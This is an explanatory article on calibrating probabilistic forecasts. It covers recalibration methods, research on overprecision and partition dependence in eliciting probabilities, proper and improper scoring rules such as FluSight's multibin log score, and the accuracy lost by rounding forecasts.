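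Rumack and colleagues prove that the expected improvement in the log score depends only on how unevenly outcomes fall across the forecast percentiles. If g(u) is the density of past outcomes at percentile u, and g(u) = 1 means calibrated, the improvement is the integral of g(u) × ln g(u). In the example, g is 2 in the two outer tenths and 0.75 elsewhere, so the improvement is 0.2 × 2 × ln 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 × ln 0.75, or about 0.10. This is equivalent to raising the probability of what happens from 30% to 33%. The proof applies to continuous forecasts and assumes that future outcomes will follow the same pattern as past ones.

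The method treats inflation as a continuous quantity, but Resin and colleagues point out that the same notions of calibration apply to any outcomes that have an order. Wide categories make the percentiles less exact, because nobody knows how the forecaster would have divided the probability within each category.

The correction multiplies the probability already in each category, so an empty category stays empty. If earlier outcomes fell in ranges that the economist had ruled out, they would count as percentiles of 0 or 100 and show that the forecasts were too narrow, but the corrected forecast would still give those ranges no probability. It therefore makes sense to fill the empty categories in all the forecasts before calculating the percentiles.

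Weather forecasters sometimes correct the probability of exceeding each category boundary separately. *Statistical post-processing yields accurate probabilistic forecasts from Artificial Intelligence weather models* (2025) describes IMPROVER, an operational system that does this. For each threshold, such as a given amount of rain, the system sorts the previous 30 days of forecasts into seven groups by their stated chance of exceeding it. It compares each group's average forecast with how often the weather exceeded the threshold, then joins the seven points with straight lines to form a correction curve.

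Correcting each boundary separately lets the correction differ from one boundary to the next, but each boundary then needs enough data, and 30 days may contain few or no cases of very heavy rain. Separate corrections can also contradict each other. If one raised the chance of inflation above 2.5% to 25% while another lowered the chance of inflation above 2.0% to 20%, the range from 2.0% to 2.5% would have a probability of −5%. Someone would then have to adjust the probabilities so that inflation is never more likely to exceed the higher boundary than the lower one.

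### Twenty-seven influenza forecasters

Rumack and colleagues tested their method on 27 forecasters, mostly computer models, from a US influenza forecasting network. Each had forecast nine seasons, from 2010–11 to 2018–19, for ten regions and the whole country. The forecasts divided the percentage of doctor's visits involving influenza-like illness into ranges 0.1 percentage points wide.

The researchers estimated the curve G in two ways, one that followed the past percentiles closely and one that fitted a smooth curve with only two parameters. They took a weighted average of the two corrected forecasts and the original, using the weights that gave the best log score on other seasons. Including the original limits the error a correction can add when the record is too short to support one.

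A forecaster's errors change during an epidemic. Many models predict too little change from week to week, so their forecasts are too low while cases are rising and too high while they are falling. These errors could cancel out over a whole season, so the researchers corrected each forecast using only forecasts from other seasons made within three weeks of the same date.

For forecasts one to four weeks ahead, the correction improved the average log score of almost every forecaster. The average gain was about as large as that from forecasting one week closer to the event. Calibration became almost perfect for all but two forecasters, both of which had been less accurate than a uniform forecast. The test used later seasons to correct forecasts for earlier ones, which would be impossible in practice, although the models stayed the same throughout.

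The two-parameter curve improved the average forecaster's forecasts after two seasons, or roughly 150 past outcomes, while the more flexible curve needed four seasons, or about 300. These outcomes came from neighbouring regions and weeks, so they contained less information than the same number of unrelated ones. An economist who answers one survey a quarter would need almost 40 years to collect 150 outcomes.

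When the researchers combined the forecasts of all 27 forecasters, correcting the combined forecast worked better than correcting each forecaster's forecasts before combining them. This fits the earlier finding that an average of calibrated forecasts can be miscalibrated.

Results were weaker for questions about the whole season, such as which week would be the peak, and only about three-quarters of the forecasters improved on them. By the end of a season the peak has already passed, and a good model puts almost 100% on the right week. The method records the outcome at the middle of that week's category, which is then at about the 50th percentile of the forecast. Many outcomes near the 50th percentile make the forecaster look too cautious, so the correction wrongly sharpens forecasts from earlier in the season, when the peak was still uncertain.

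### Methods for extreme outcomes

Several recent methods concentrate on very high or very low outcomes, where an error can matter most.

A record of percentiles can look perfect even when the forecasts of extreme outcomes are poor. *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (Shahroudi and Kull, 2026) shows this with two simulated groups of forecasts whose errors are equal and opposite. Together the groups produce evenly spread percentiles, so the usual correction changes nothing and the forecasts above the chosen threshold remain wrong.

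The PostTail method first adjusts the probability of passing the threshold, using a fitted curve like those for yes-or-no questions. It then adjusts how the forecast divides the probability beyond the threshold, using only past outcomes that fell there. The categories below the threshold keep the same probabilities relative to one another.

If the threshold is 2.0% inflation, the 2001 economist gave a 35% chance of passing it, with 30% on the sixth range and 5% on the seventh. The seventh range therefore had one-seventh of the upper tail. Suppose that past forecasts of 35% came true 40% of the time, and that two-sevenths of the outcomes above the threshold fell in the highest part of the tail, which the forecasts had given one-seventh of the tail's probability. The sixth range then gets 5/7 of 40%, or 29%, and the seventh gets 2/7 of 40%, or 11%. The fourth and fifth ranges shrink proportionally,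 to 14% and 46%.

Shahroudi and Kull tested PostTail on eight standard datasets, setting the threshold so that 10% of the training outcomes exceeded it. For an ordinary neural network, PostTail reduced the average calibration error in the upper tail from 17.4 to 13.6 percentage points, while a single correction of the whole forecast reduced it to 16.5. Across all the networks they trained, PostTail had the smaller tail error in 80 of 120 comparisons, but the smaller overall error in only 46.

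An error of 13.6 points is still large. In simulations with very few outcomes above the threshold, the correction could make calibration worse, and the researchers had to shrink it towards no change to limit the harm. PostTail also can't add probability above the threshold if the forecast puts none there, as would be the case in the inflation example with a threshold of 3.0%.

*Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration* (Wessel and Allen, 2026) extends the idea to the whole scale. It divides the scale into zones and applies the percentile method within each, using only the past outcomes that fell there. It then rescales the zones' probabilities so that each zone's average matches how often outcomes fell in it.

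A test of the zone method used forecasts of hourly electricity prices in Germany in 2019 and 2020. Prices can fall below zero when generation exceeds demand, and they did so in 1.9% of hours between 2015 and 2020. The original neural network was well calibrated overall and gave negative prices about the right total probability, but it put too much of that probability on prices far below zero. A single correction of the whole forecast left this error almost unchanged, while the zone method reduced it by 92%.

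The average score for all prices became about 2% worse, rising from 2.65 to 2.70 on a continuous version of the ranked probability score. Wessel and Allen consider this a small loss in exchange for better forecasts of rare and costly events. That is reasonable for a company that loses money mainly when prices are negative, but someone who cares equally about every hour would do better with the original forecasts.

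Forecasters can also change how a model learns, instead of correcting its forecasts afterwards. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of weather model with an added penalty for poor calibration at high wind speeds. They used forecasts for 124 UK weather stations and set the threshold for high wind at 12.5 metres per second, which about 2.5% of observations exceeded.

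In the simplest model, the penalty reduced the calibration error at high wind speeds by 65% but increased the overall error by 187%. The overall error had been small to begin with, though, and in absolute terms the improvement at high speeds was larger than the deterioration elsewhere.

Wessel and colleagues also trained one type of neural network 100 times with the same data and settings, changing only the random numbers used in training. The 100 versions had almost the same average score and overall calibration, but some were reasonably calibrated at high wind speeds and others were badly wrong. Someone comparing their average scores could not have told which versions were reliable at those speeds.

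## Do people spread probability better when asked about every category?

When people have to give a probability for every range of a quantity, their forecasts are usually wider and contain the true value more often. Asking this way is an alternative to correcting a forecast afterwards. But people's answers also depend on which ranges they see, so the same belief can produce different forecasts.

### One interval or every range

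Psychologists often ask people for a 90% interval, two numbers that should have the true value between them nine times out of ten. Most people's intervals are much too narrow. In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) showed people the full scale of possible answers, divided into ranges, and asked for the probability of each range. The probabilities had to add up to 100%.

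To compare the two methods, the researchers then worked out a 90% interval from these answers. They started with the most likely range and added its neighbours as long as the total stayed at or below 90%, then added enough of the next range to reach 90%. Suppose someone gives a 5% chance of a temperature in the 50s, 50% for the 60s, 30% for the 70s and 15% for the 80s. The 60s and 70s add up to 80%, and two-thirds of the 80s supplies the other 10%, so the interval runs from 60 to about 87 degrees.

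In all three experiments, the intervals worked out from the ranges contained the true value more often:

| Question | People | Right with one 90% interval | Right with every range |
|---|---|---|---|
| High temperature in Pittsburgh a month later | 103 | 74% | 88% |
| High temperature in Washington, DC a month later | 116 | 29% | 74% |
| Year in which each 20th-century US president was first elected | 334 | 54% | 77% |

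People who used the ranges were close to the 90% target only in the first experiment. In the other two, they were still overconfident by 16 and 13 percentage points.

The temperature experiments are weaker evidence than the one about presidents. Everyone in each experiment forecast nearly the same weather, so one unusual week could have changed all the results. In the second experiment, different people used the two methods, and only 24 gave a single interval.

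The actual temperatures also fell near the middle of the scales. In Washington they were between 31°F and 40°F, and both scales had their midpoint at about 35°F, so people who treated the midpoint as a hint would have done well. However, people who saw the ranges did not centre their intervals significantly closer to the truth than people who saw none. The third experiment largely avoids this problem because the presidents' election years were spread across the whole century.

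The method mainly widened people's intervals. For the presidents, the average interval was 18 years wide when people named it directly and 36 years wide when the researchers worked it out from the probabilities people gave each range. This helped because people's intervals had been too narrow. As in the temperature experiments, the centres were no more accurate, so the method didn't give people a better idea of the answer.

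Haran and colleagues think the method works mainly because it makes people consider values they would otherwise overlook. They also point to earlier findings that people are less overconfident when they judge the probability of a given interval than when they produce one themselves. They report that people who had already used the ranges gave wider single intervals (21 years on average) than people who had not (16 years), and they take this as evidence that the method changes how people think.

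### Wider forecasts from more confident people

Alternatively, people may put some probability on unlikely ranges only because the form makes them think they should. Hu and Simmons (2023) tested this in ten preregistered experiments, reported in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?* People predicted either the results of American football and basketball games or how many survey respondents would prefer, say, pizza to pasta. Some then gave a probability for every range. Everyone then said how likely their original prediction was to be right, or to be within a few points of the answer.

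Giving a probability for every range usually made people more confident. In the nine experiments with a control group that only made a prediction, the average change in stated likelihood ranged from a fall of one percentage point to a rise of 5.4 points. Five of the rises were statistically significant, and the fall was not. These people were already very overconfident. In one football experiment, they gave themselves an average 60.5% chance of predicting a team's score to within five points, but they did so only 37.7% of the time.

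Yet in most of the experiments that allowed a comparison, the 90% intervals calculated from the ranges were again wider than the ones people gave directly. Both results can be true of the same person, who might put 75% on the three ranges nearest their prediction and scatter the other 25% over distant ones. The scattered 25% widens the 90% interval, while seeing 75% so close to the prediction makes them feel confident in it.

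Two of the basketball experiments support the idea that people fill in ranges because they feel they should. One group first ticked every range that might contain the answer, then gave a probability for each range. More than 60% of them put some probability on ranges they had just left unticked. Ticking the ranges without giving probabilities had no clear effect on confidence, so the rise seems to come from assigning the numbers. Writing down a reason against your own answer, by contrast, reduced overconfidence in Koriat and colleagues' experiments. The methods may differ because a list of ranges shows people that other outcomes exist without giving them a reason to believe in those outcomes.

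Hu and Simmons also tried and failed to replicate the finding that using the ranges makes people's later intervals wider. This leaves little evidence that the method changes how people think. It can still produce better forecasts, because probability that someone assigns to a range out of politeness counts as much as any other if the outcome falls in that range. The forecast to use is the set of probabilities, not the person's opinion of how good their prediction was.

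### The pull towards equal probabilities

People who feel obliged to give every range some probability will give more to any part of the scale that is divided into more ranges. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen studied this tendency, called partition dependence, in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005). They suggest that people start by treating all the listed outcomes as equally likely, then adjust too little for what they know. Their five studies found the bias for both separate events and continuous quantities. It was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis, whose work includes asking others for probabilities, showed it too.

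Wording alone can change the probability people give to an event. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two possibilities, yes and no, while "Will the hottest day next week be Sunday?" suggests seven, one for each day. Both questions are about the same event, but someone who knows nothing about the weather that week might answer 50% to the first and 14% to the second.

Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated a 2003 study of such questions with 603 Americans. Half of them saw wording that suggested yes or no, and half saw wording that suggested a longer list of alternatives. The last column of this table is a rough calculation from the averages:

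| Event | Equal chances (yes or no → longer list) | Average answer (yes or no → longer list) | Implied pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day of the week | 50% → 14% | 32% → 27% | 15% |
| Michigan wins a title contested by seven lacrosse teams | 50% → 14% | 28% → 25% | 8% |
| IBM's share price rises most of 30 companies | 50% → 3% | 20% → 18% | 4% |
| The hottest day is one of five named days | 50% → 71% | 57% → 67% | 47% |
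| A job applicant gets an offer, with ten possible outcomes | 50% → 10% | 60% → 48% | 31% |

Calculating the implied pull requires assuming that each answer mixes a real belief, which doesn't depend on the wording, with an equal split, which does. For the job applicant, changing the wording moved the equal split by 40 points and the average answer by 12.4 points, so the equal split seems to make up 12.4/40, or 31%, of the answer.

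The five figures average about 21%, but they vary too much to support a general rule. The effect for IBM could easily be due to chance, and the one for the lacrosse title was significant in only one of two tests. Most of the effects were smaller than in the original study. In a separate question, people chose between a safe payment and a bet on IBM's share price, and the wording made no reliable difference to how many took the bet.

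Partition dependence also seems to affect people who bet money. *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field* reports clear evidence of it in a two-hour laboratory market and a market on basketball and World Cup football that ran for several weeks. Prices in real markets on economic statistics and horse races showed a similar pattern. According to Caltech, where one of the researchers worked, the racing data covered 6.3 million starts, and bettors gave longshots a better chance when there were fewer other horses. A longshot really is more likely to win a small race, so the racing pattern alone is not convincing. The researchers argue that no other explanation fits all four sets of results.

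One theory of how people judge probabilities, *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, explains the bias by assuming that people imagine or remember a limited number of cases and combine them with a starting assumption that all the alternatives are equally likely. In a simple version, this matches Hogg's method of adding a constant α to the count in every category, so people may already be making a similar correction in their heads. The pull towards an equal split gets weaker when people know more cases, as Fox and Clemen found, and stronger when there are more categories. With 20 cases and α = 1, the equal split makes up 17% of the answer for four categories and 29% for eight.

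### The same belief in four ranges and in eight

Suppose an economist believes there is a 20% chance of inflation below 2% next year, a 50% chance of 2% to 3%, a 20% chance of 3% to 4%, and a 10% chance of above 4%. One survey offers these four ranges. Another splits the top range into five (4% to 5%, 5% to 6%, 6% to 7%, 7% to 8%, and above 8%), making eight in total.

If an equal split makes up 20% of the economist's answer, then:

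stated probability = 0.8 × belief + 0.2 × (number of ranges covered)/(total number of ranges)

For inflation above 4%, this is 8% + 0.2 × 1/4 = 13% in the first survey and 8% + 0.2 × 5/8 = 20.5% in the second.

| Inflation | Belief | Stated with four ranges | Stated with eight ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | 20% | 21% | 18.5% |
| 2% to 3% | 50% | 45% | 42.5% |
| 3% to 4% | 20% | 21% | 18.5% |
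| Above 4% (total) | 10% | 13% | 20.5% |

The economist has learned nothing new between the two surveys, but the chance of high inflation they state in the second is more than 1.5 times what it was in the first. If the pull also grows with the number of ranges, as it does under Hogg's method, the difference is even larger.

Suppose someone thinks economists are overconfident and corrects the second forecast by mixing in another 10% of an equal split across the categories. The chance of inflation above 4% rises from 20.5% to 24.7%, almost two and a half times what the economist believes. If that belief was sound, the correction should have made the forecast more concentrated.

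To recover the belief, you subtract the equal split's contribution and divide by the remaining share: (20.5% − 12.5%)/0.8 = 10%. This is only worth doing if the belief is more accurate than the stated forecast, and it may not be. If inflation goes above 4% on 13% of the occasions when economists believe the chance is 10%, the four-range survey gives exactly the right figure, because the pull towards equality happens to cancel the economists' overconfidence. The eight-range survey still overstates the chance by 7.5 points.

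A correction fitted to one survey can therefore make the other's forecasts worse. A shift in log-odds that lowers 20.5% to 13% would be right for the eight-range survey, but it would lower an already calibrated 13% in the four-range survey to 8%. Han and Budescu's recalibration rule also has a problem when the number of ranges changes, because the probability it leaves unchanged falls from 11% with nine ranges to 7% with 14.

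### Measuring the pull

The strength of the pull can't be measured from a single survey. A stated 13% could come from a belief of 10% with a pull of 20%, or from a belief of 13% with no pull. The simplest way to measure the pull is to give the four ranges to a random half of the forecasters and the eight ranges to the rest. In this example, the two groups' average answers for inflation above 4% would differ by 7.5 points, while the equal splits differ by 37.5 points (from 25% to 62.5%). Dividing 7.5 by 37.5 gives the pull of 20%.

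*Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (Prava, Clemen and colleagues, 2016) uses a similar model to correct experts' answers. The model treats a stated probability as a weighted average of the expert's real belief, the value the partition pulls it towards, and two anchors from answers to earlier questions. The anchors matter when a survey asks about several boundaries in turn. Someone who has just given a 20% chance of inflation below 2% may give too low a chance of inflation below 3%, because 20% is still in their mind. Two surveys with the same ranges could therefore get different answers if they ask the questions in a different order.

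*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* also aims to reduce partition dependence. Its model likewise adds the support people see for an event to a term for their prior belief. If either model is right, the pull is regular enough to subtract from people's estimates. But the shares implied by Ding and Feldman's averages ran from 4% to 47%, so a figure measured on one question may be badly wrong for another.

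Without such a test, a survey designer can still choose ranges that informed people would consider roughly equally likely, so that splitting probability equally between them does little harm. For the economist above, that means dividing the 2% to 3% range more finely and leaving the top range whole, unless the forecast's users care about the difference between 5% and 8% inflation.

### What economists do with their ranges

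The European Central Bank and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia both ask professional forecasters to give probabilities for ranges of economic outcomes. Some give most of the ranges no probability. Of the two economists in the previous section who forecast inflation in early 2001, one used four of the nine ranges and the other used two. If each had spread 20% of their probability equally over all nine ranges, every range would have had at least 2.2%.

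The simplest model of partition dependence therefore doesn't describe these two economists. They may have known enough to resist the bias, rounded small probabilities down to zero, or divided their probability among only the ranges they took seriously. Two forecasts can't show how common this is, but many other economists in the survey also gave end ranges zero probability. Inflation sometimes fell in a range that had been given none.

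The European Central Bank has also changed its ranges, most of all during the financial crisis:

| Survey date | Inflation: number of ranges | Inflation: end ranges | Growth: number of ranges | Growth: end ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2008 | 9 | Below 0%, above 3.5% | 10 | Below 0%, above 4% |
| Early 2009 | 10 | Below 0%, above 4% | 12 | Below −1%, above 4% |
| Mid-2009 | 14 | Below −2%, above 4% | 24 | Below −6%, above 4% |
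| 2010 to 2017 | 12 | Below −1%, above 4% | 12 | Below −1%, above 4% |

In early 2009, an economist who was sure that the economy would shrink by between 3% and 5% had to put 100% on "below −1%". By the middle of the year, the same economist could spread that probability over several ranges. The second forecast would look less certain even though the economist's belief hadn't changed. The new ranges might also have led economists to put more probability on a deep recession, at a time when bad news also justified doing so. Comparing the two surveys can't separate these effects.

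Ranges can also leave out what happens, or cover it too broadly to be useful. Haran and colleagues give the example of Freddie Mac, a large US mortgage company, whose online calculator for home buyers rejected any forecast that house prices would fall. US prices then fell for almost three years, at one point by 12% a year. A survey with open-ended ranges at both ends covers every outcome, but with the ranges used from 2010 to 2017, the euro area's average inflation of more than 8% in 2022 would have fallen in the same range as 4.5%.

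It is harder to tell whether economists' distributions are too narrow for the near future and too wide for the distant future. Han and Budescu's results seem at first to suggest something like this for inflation and growth, but not for unemployment. For inflation and growth, the average value of the parameter that worked best in hindsight was generally higher for forecasts further ahead, which would usually mean that those forecasts needed to be more concentrated.

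But a few very large values dominate these averages. Across all inflation forecasts, the average parameter was 7.1 while the median was 0.91. The parameters also reflect hindsight and the rule's sideways shifts, so they don't measure width alone.

A better test compares the spread economists state with the size of their errors. If their distributions for inflation five years ahead have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, but outcomes typically miss the centre by 0.8 points, the distributions are too narrow. At long horizons this test needs many years of data. An economist who makes a five-year forecast every quarter from 2001 to 2017 produces 68 forecasts, but they cover only 17 years, and a single recession or energy shock can affect several of those years.

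## When does spreading probability improve a score, and when does it cost accuracy?

Spreading probability improves a forecast's expected score when it brings the forecast closer to the true chances, and worsens it when it moves the forecast further away. Since nobody knows the true chances, anyone choosing a correction has to weigh how much it would worsen the score if the forecaster was right against how much it would improve the score if the forecaster was too confident. This trade-off depends on how the forecasts are scored, and a badly designed scoring rule can even give better scores to overconfident forecasts.

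### What each mistake costs

Suppose an event's true chance is q and a forecaster states p. Compared with stating q, the forecaster's expected penalty rises by:

- Log score: q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))
- Brier score (yes-or-no version): (q − p)²

| True chance | Stated | Extra log penalty | Extra Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 66% | 0.0036 | 0.0016 |
| 66% | 70% | 0.0037 | 0.0016 |
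| 99% | 95% | 0.025 | 0.0016 |
| 95% | 99% | 0.041 | 0.0016 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 0.046 | 0.0024 |
| 95% | 99.9% | 0.148 | 0.0024 |
| 95% | 100% | Infinite | 0.0025 |

The Brier score penalizes a forecast that is four points too confident as much as one that is four points too cautious, anywhere on the scale. The log score penalizes both errors more heavily near 0% and 100%, and it penalizes overconfidence more than caution. Saying 99% when the true probability is 95% carries an expected penalty about two-thirds larger than saying 95% when the true probability is 99%.

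You can think of these log penalties as betting losses. *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* explains that the difference between two forecasters' average log scores gives the typical winnings when one forecaster bets optimally at prices set by the other. If your 99% forecast sets the prices and a rival correctly believes the probability is 95%, the rival's money typically grows by about 4% per bet.

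Suppose you must either leave all your 99% forecasts alone or lower them all to 95%, and you don't know which figure is right. The log score favours lowering them if you think there is more than a 37% chance that 95% is right, while the Brier score requires a chance above 50%. If you can state any number, both scores favour the same one. Someone who thinks 95% and 99% are equally likely to be right should say 97%. The log score is therefore a reason for caution when you must choose between two imperfect rules, but not a reason to report less confidence than you have.

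### The decisions behind a score

Suppose a hospital can spend £30,000 preparing for a surge in patients that would otherwise cost it £1 million. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of a surge is above 3%. If the true chance is 5% but the forecast is 1%, the hospital doesn't prepare, and its expected loss is £50,000 instead of £30,000. If the true chance is 1% but the forecast is 5%, it spends £30,000 to avoid an expected loss of £10,000, so either mistake costs it £20,000 on average.

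Too much caution can also harm patients. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation* (2026) notes that measures to provide hospital and intensive-care beds displaced planned care, such as elective surgery.

A wrong forecast changes a decision only if the decision's threshold, c, lies between the stated chance, p, and the true chance, q. The mistake then costs |q − c| for every £1 at stake. Averaging this cost over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives (q − p)²/2, which is half the extra Brier penalty. Weighting the cost at each threshold by 1/(c(1 − c)) and adding up the results gives exactly the extra log penalty.

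The Brier score therefore suits a forecaster whose audience faces every threshold equally often. The log score gives a decision with a 1% threshold about 25 times the weight of one with a 50% threshold, which is why it penalizes understating a small risk so heavily. When people hear 1% and the truth is 5%, their worst mistakes are in decisions with thresholds just above 1%, where the weight is greatest. If you know your threshold, you can ignore both scores and consider only whether a correction would change your decision.

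### A score that rewarded overconfidence

Until the 2018–19 season, the FluSight influenza competition used a score that gave teams a reason to exaggerate. Teams forecast the percentage of doctor's visits for influenza-like illness, in ranges 0.1 percentage points wide, and the weeks when the season would start and peak. In *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health*, Lutz, Huynh and colleagues (2019) describe the score as the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to a window around the outcome. The window extended five ranges either side for the percentage of visits and one week either side for timing. FluSight left out the minus sign, so higher scores were better and a perfect score was 0.

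The organisers chose this "multibin" log score because it hardly matters to a health official whether 2.3% or 2.4% of visits involve influenza-like illness, and because the window made the score less sensitive to later corrections of the data. But in a 2019 letter, the statistician Johannes Bracher showed that honest forecasts would not get the best expected score. *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score* (Bracher, 2021) gives the full argument.

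With a window of one week either side, it works like this:

1. Take the forecaster's report and replace each week's probability with the average for that week and its two neighbours. This gives a blurred version of the report.
2. The probability in the window around any week is three times that week's blurred probability. The multibin score is therefore the ordinary log score of the blurred report, plus ln 3.
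3. The ln 3 is the same whatever the forecaster reports, so it can't affect the choice.
4. The ordinary log score is proper, so the forecaster does best if the blurred report equals their belief.
5. Blurring spreads a forecast out, so the report has to be narrower than the belief.

Blurring a forecast over three weeks adds 2/3 week² to its variance. If a report matches the belief exactly after blurring, the report's variance before blurring must be 2/3 week² less than the belief's.

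In one of Bracher's examples, a forecaster thinks influenza will peak between weeks 2 and 6, most likely in week 4. The best report puts 1/2 on week 3 and 1/2 on week 5:

| Peak week | Belief | Probability in the window, honest report | Probability in the window, best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
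| Expected score | | −0.64 | −0.46 |

The best report gives no probability to week 4, the week the forecaster considers most likely. If the peak comes in week 4, the report still gets the maximum score because weeks 3 and 5 are both inside the window. Under the ordinary log score, the same report would have a two-thirds chance of an infinite penalty.

The score could also reward false certainty. A forecaster who thinks weeks 3, 4 and 5 are equally likely can guarantee a perfect score by claiming to be 100% sure of week 4.

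Bracher then altered real forecasts that a leading team at Los Alamos National Laboratory had made for the whole United States in 2016–17. The altered versions had better average scores on all seven FluSight forecasting targets. For the percentage of visits one week ahead, the score rose from −0.30 to −0.19, equivalent to raising the typical probability in the window from 74% to 83%. For the season's peak percentage, it rose only from −0.62 to −0.59. Some of the altered forecasts were rows of spikes with gaps between them, which Bracher thought unlikely to be useful to health officials. The test covered only one team and one season, but the mathematical argument doesn't depend on this test.

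### The organisers' reply and the scores that followed

Nicholas Reich and others involved in FluSight replied to the letter by discussing how useful different scores are in public health. They had already acknowledged that the multibin score was not proper, and they emphasised "public health interpretability" in the title of their reply. The multibin score is easier to explain because it converts directly into the typical probability that a forecast gave to values close to the truth.

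Bracher strongly doubted that any team had deliberately exploited the multibin score, but warned that teams could do so by accident if they tuned their models to it. *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts* reports that the FluSight Network, a group of collaborating teams, did not modify its forecasts to exploit the score. Most of its individual models were tuned to the ordinary log score, but the network used the multibin score to choose the weights for its combined forecasts. This could still have exaggerated confidence by accident, though less than tuning the models to the multibin score would have, because the weights could only favour models whose forecasts were already narrow.

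There is also some evidence that the teams weren't exaggerating their confidence. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) examined two models' one-week-ahead forecasts from 2016–17. Their 80% intervals contained 88% and 100% of the outcomes, so both models were too cautious. The paper, which Reich co-wrote, describes the multibin score as improper.

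The CDC changed the score starting with the 2019–20 season. *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* attributes the change to Bracher's letter and the reply. The new score was the ordinary log score of the single range or week that happened, but it could not go below −10. Bracher and colleagues note that this limit makes the score improper again. Forecasters can improve their expected score by giving zero probability to any category they consider less likely than about 1 in 8,000, because the limit caps the penalty for being wrong and they can move the probability to other categories. This incentive is much weaker than the one Bracher found in the multibin score.

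When FluSight switched to forecasting hospital admissions, Mathis and colleagues evaluated the forecasts with the weighted interval score, which is proper. CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* used it too, after taking logarithms of the admissions so that large states would not dominate. The score averages the penalties for several intervals and for the median. For a 95% interval, the penalty is the interval's width plus 40 times the distance by which the outcome misses it.

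This penalty gives an exact rule for when to widen an interval. Raising the top of a 95% interval by one admission always adds 1 to the score (lower is better) and subtracts 40 if the outcome is above the interval. Raising it therefore improves the expected score if the chance of an outcome above the interval is more than 1 in 40, or 2.5%, which is the chance a 95% interval should leave on each side.

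After a surprise, the weighted interval score can favour the narrower of two forecasts. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count, such as the number of hospital beds needed, one with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, the other with an average of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. If the true number is 190, the wider forecast gets the better log score because it gave 190 a slightly higher probability, but the narrower one gets the better weighted interval score because it was closer. A hospital that prepared for the 95th percentile would have had 118 beds under the wider forecast and 128 under the narrower one. Bracher and colleagues argue that the choice of score should depend on the consequences of different errors, and that the log score may suit cases where a single badly misguided forecast is very harmful.

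### Minimum probabilities with many categories

Giving every category a minimum probability prevents infinite log penalties, but the probability this uses up grows with the number of categories. If a forecast puts 100% on one of 50 categories, a 1% minimum moves 49 percentage points from that category to the others. FluSight's forecasts of doctor's visits had 131 ranges, so a 1% minimum would have required a total of at least 131%.

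Even a small minimum probability for each range can change a forecast's meaning. Of FluSight's 131 ranges, 81 were above 5% of visits. If a team expected about 2% of visits but gave every range a probability of at least 0.3%, it would be forecasting a 24% chance that the figure would exceed 5%.

It is better to decide first how much probability all the empty categories should have in total, then divide it among them. The best total is how often the forecaster's outcomes fall in categories they had left empty. Suppose a forecaster uses three of 50 categories. A 1% minimum in each of the other 47 leaves only 53% for those three, which adds 0.63 to the log penalty whenever one of them happens. Sharing a total of 2% among the 47 adds only 0.02, but gives each empty category only 0.04%. The 1% minimum gives a better average score than the 2% total only if the outcome falls outside the three chosen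 categories more than 16% of the time.

### Rare events

A 1% minimum can also reverse a decision about a single rare event. Suppose a company could spend £100,000 a year to prevent an accident that would cost £1 billion. If the annual chance of the accident is one in a million, the expected loss is £1,000 a year and the precaution isn't worth the money. If the minimum raises the forecast to 1%, the expected loss becomes £10 million and the precaution seems worth it. With 1,000 such sites, the company would expect ten accidents a year instead of one every thousand years.

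Stating 1% when the true probability is one in a million barely changes the average score, adding 0.0001 to the expected Brier penalty and 0.010 to the expected log penalty. The opposite mistake, stating one in a million when the true probability is 1%, also adds 0.0001 to the Brier penalty but adds 0.082 to the log penalty. A correction that raises tiny probabilities this much can therefore look harmless or even prudent when judged by average scores, while making the forecasts useless for deciding which risks to reduce.

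The original figure may still be too low. But in the earlier example, allowing for a flawed calculation raised the estimate only from one in a billion to about one in a million, which is 10,000 times smaller than 1%.

### How much accuracy does rounding lose?

Rounding forecasts into a few broad levels moves the most extreme ones towards the middle, so it is a crude way to spread probability. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman, Baker and colleagues measured the effect of rounding on 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people in the Good Judgment Project. They divided the scale into two, three or seven equal levels and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its level. They also tested the official US intelligence scale, whose seven levels are narrower at the ends. "Almost certain", for example, means 95% to 99%.

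For each of 380 yes-or-no questions, they calculated how much worse the Brier score became. These are the average changes:

| Forecasters | Official seven levels | Seven equal levels | Three levels | Two levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.7% worse | 1.9% worse | 12% worse | 31% worse |
| Alone, untrained | 0.5% worse | 0.5% worse | 6% worse | 15% worse |
| Team, trained | 0.8% worse | 3.3% worse | 18% worse | 49% worse |
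| Superforecasters | 6.1% worse | 40% worse | 236% worse | 562% worse |

The superforecasters' percentages are so large partly because their original penalties were tiny. Someone who says 99% and is right has a penalty of 0.0001. Rounding the forecast to 93%, the midpoint of the top seventh, raises the penalty to 0.0051, which is about 50 times as much but still very small.

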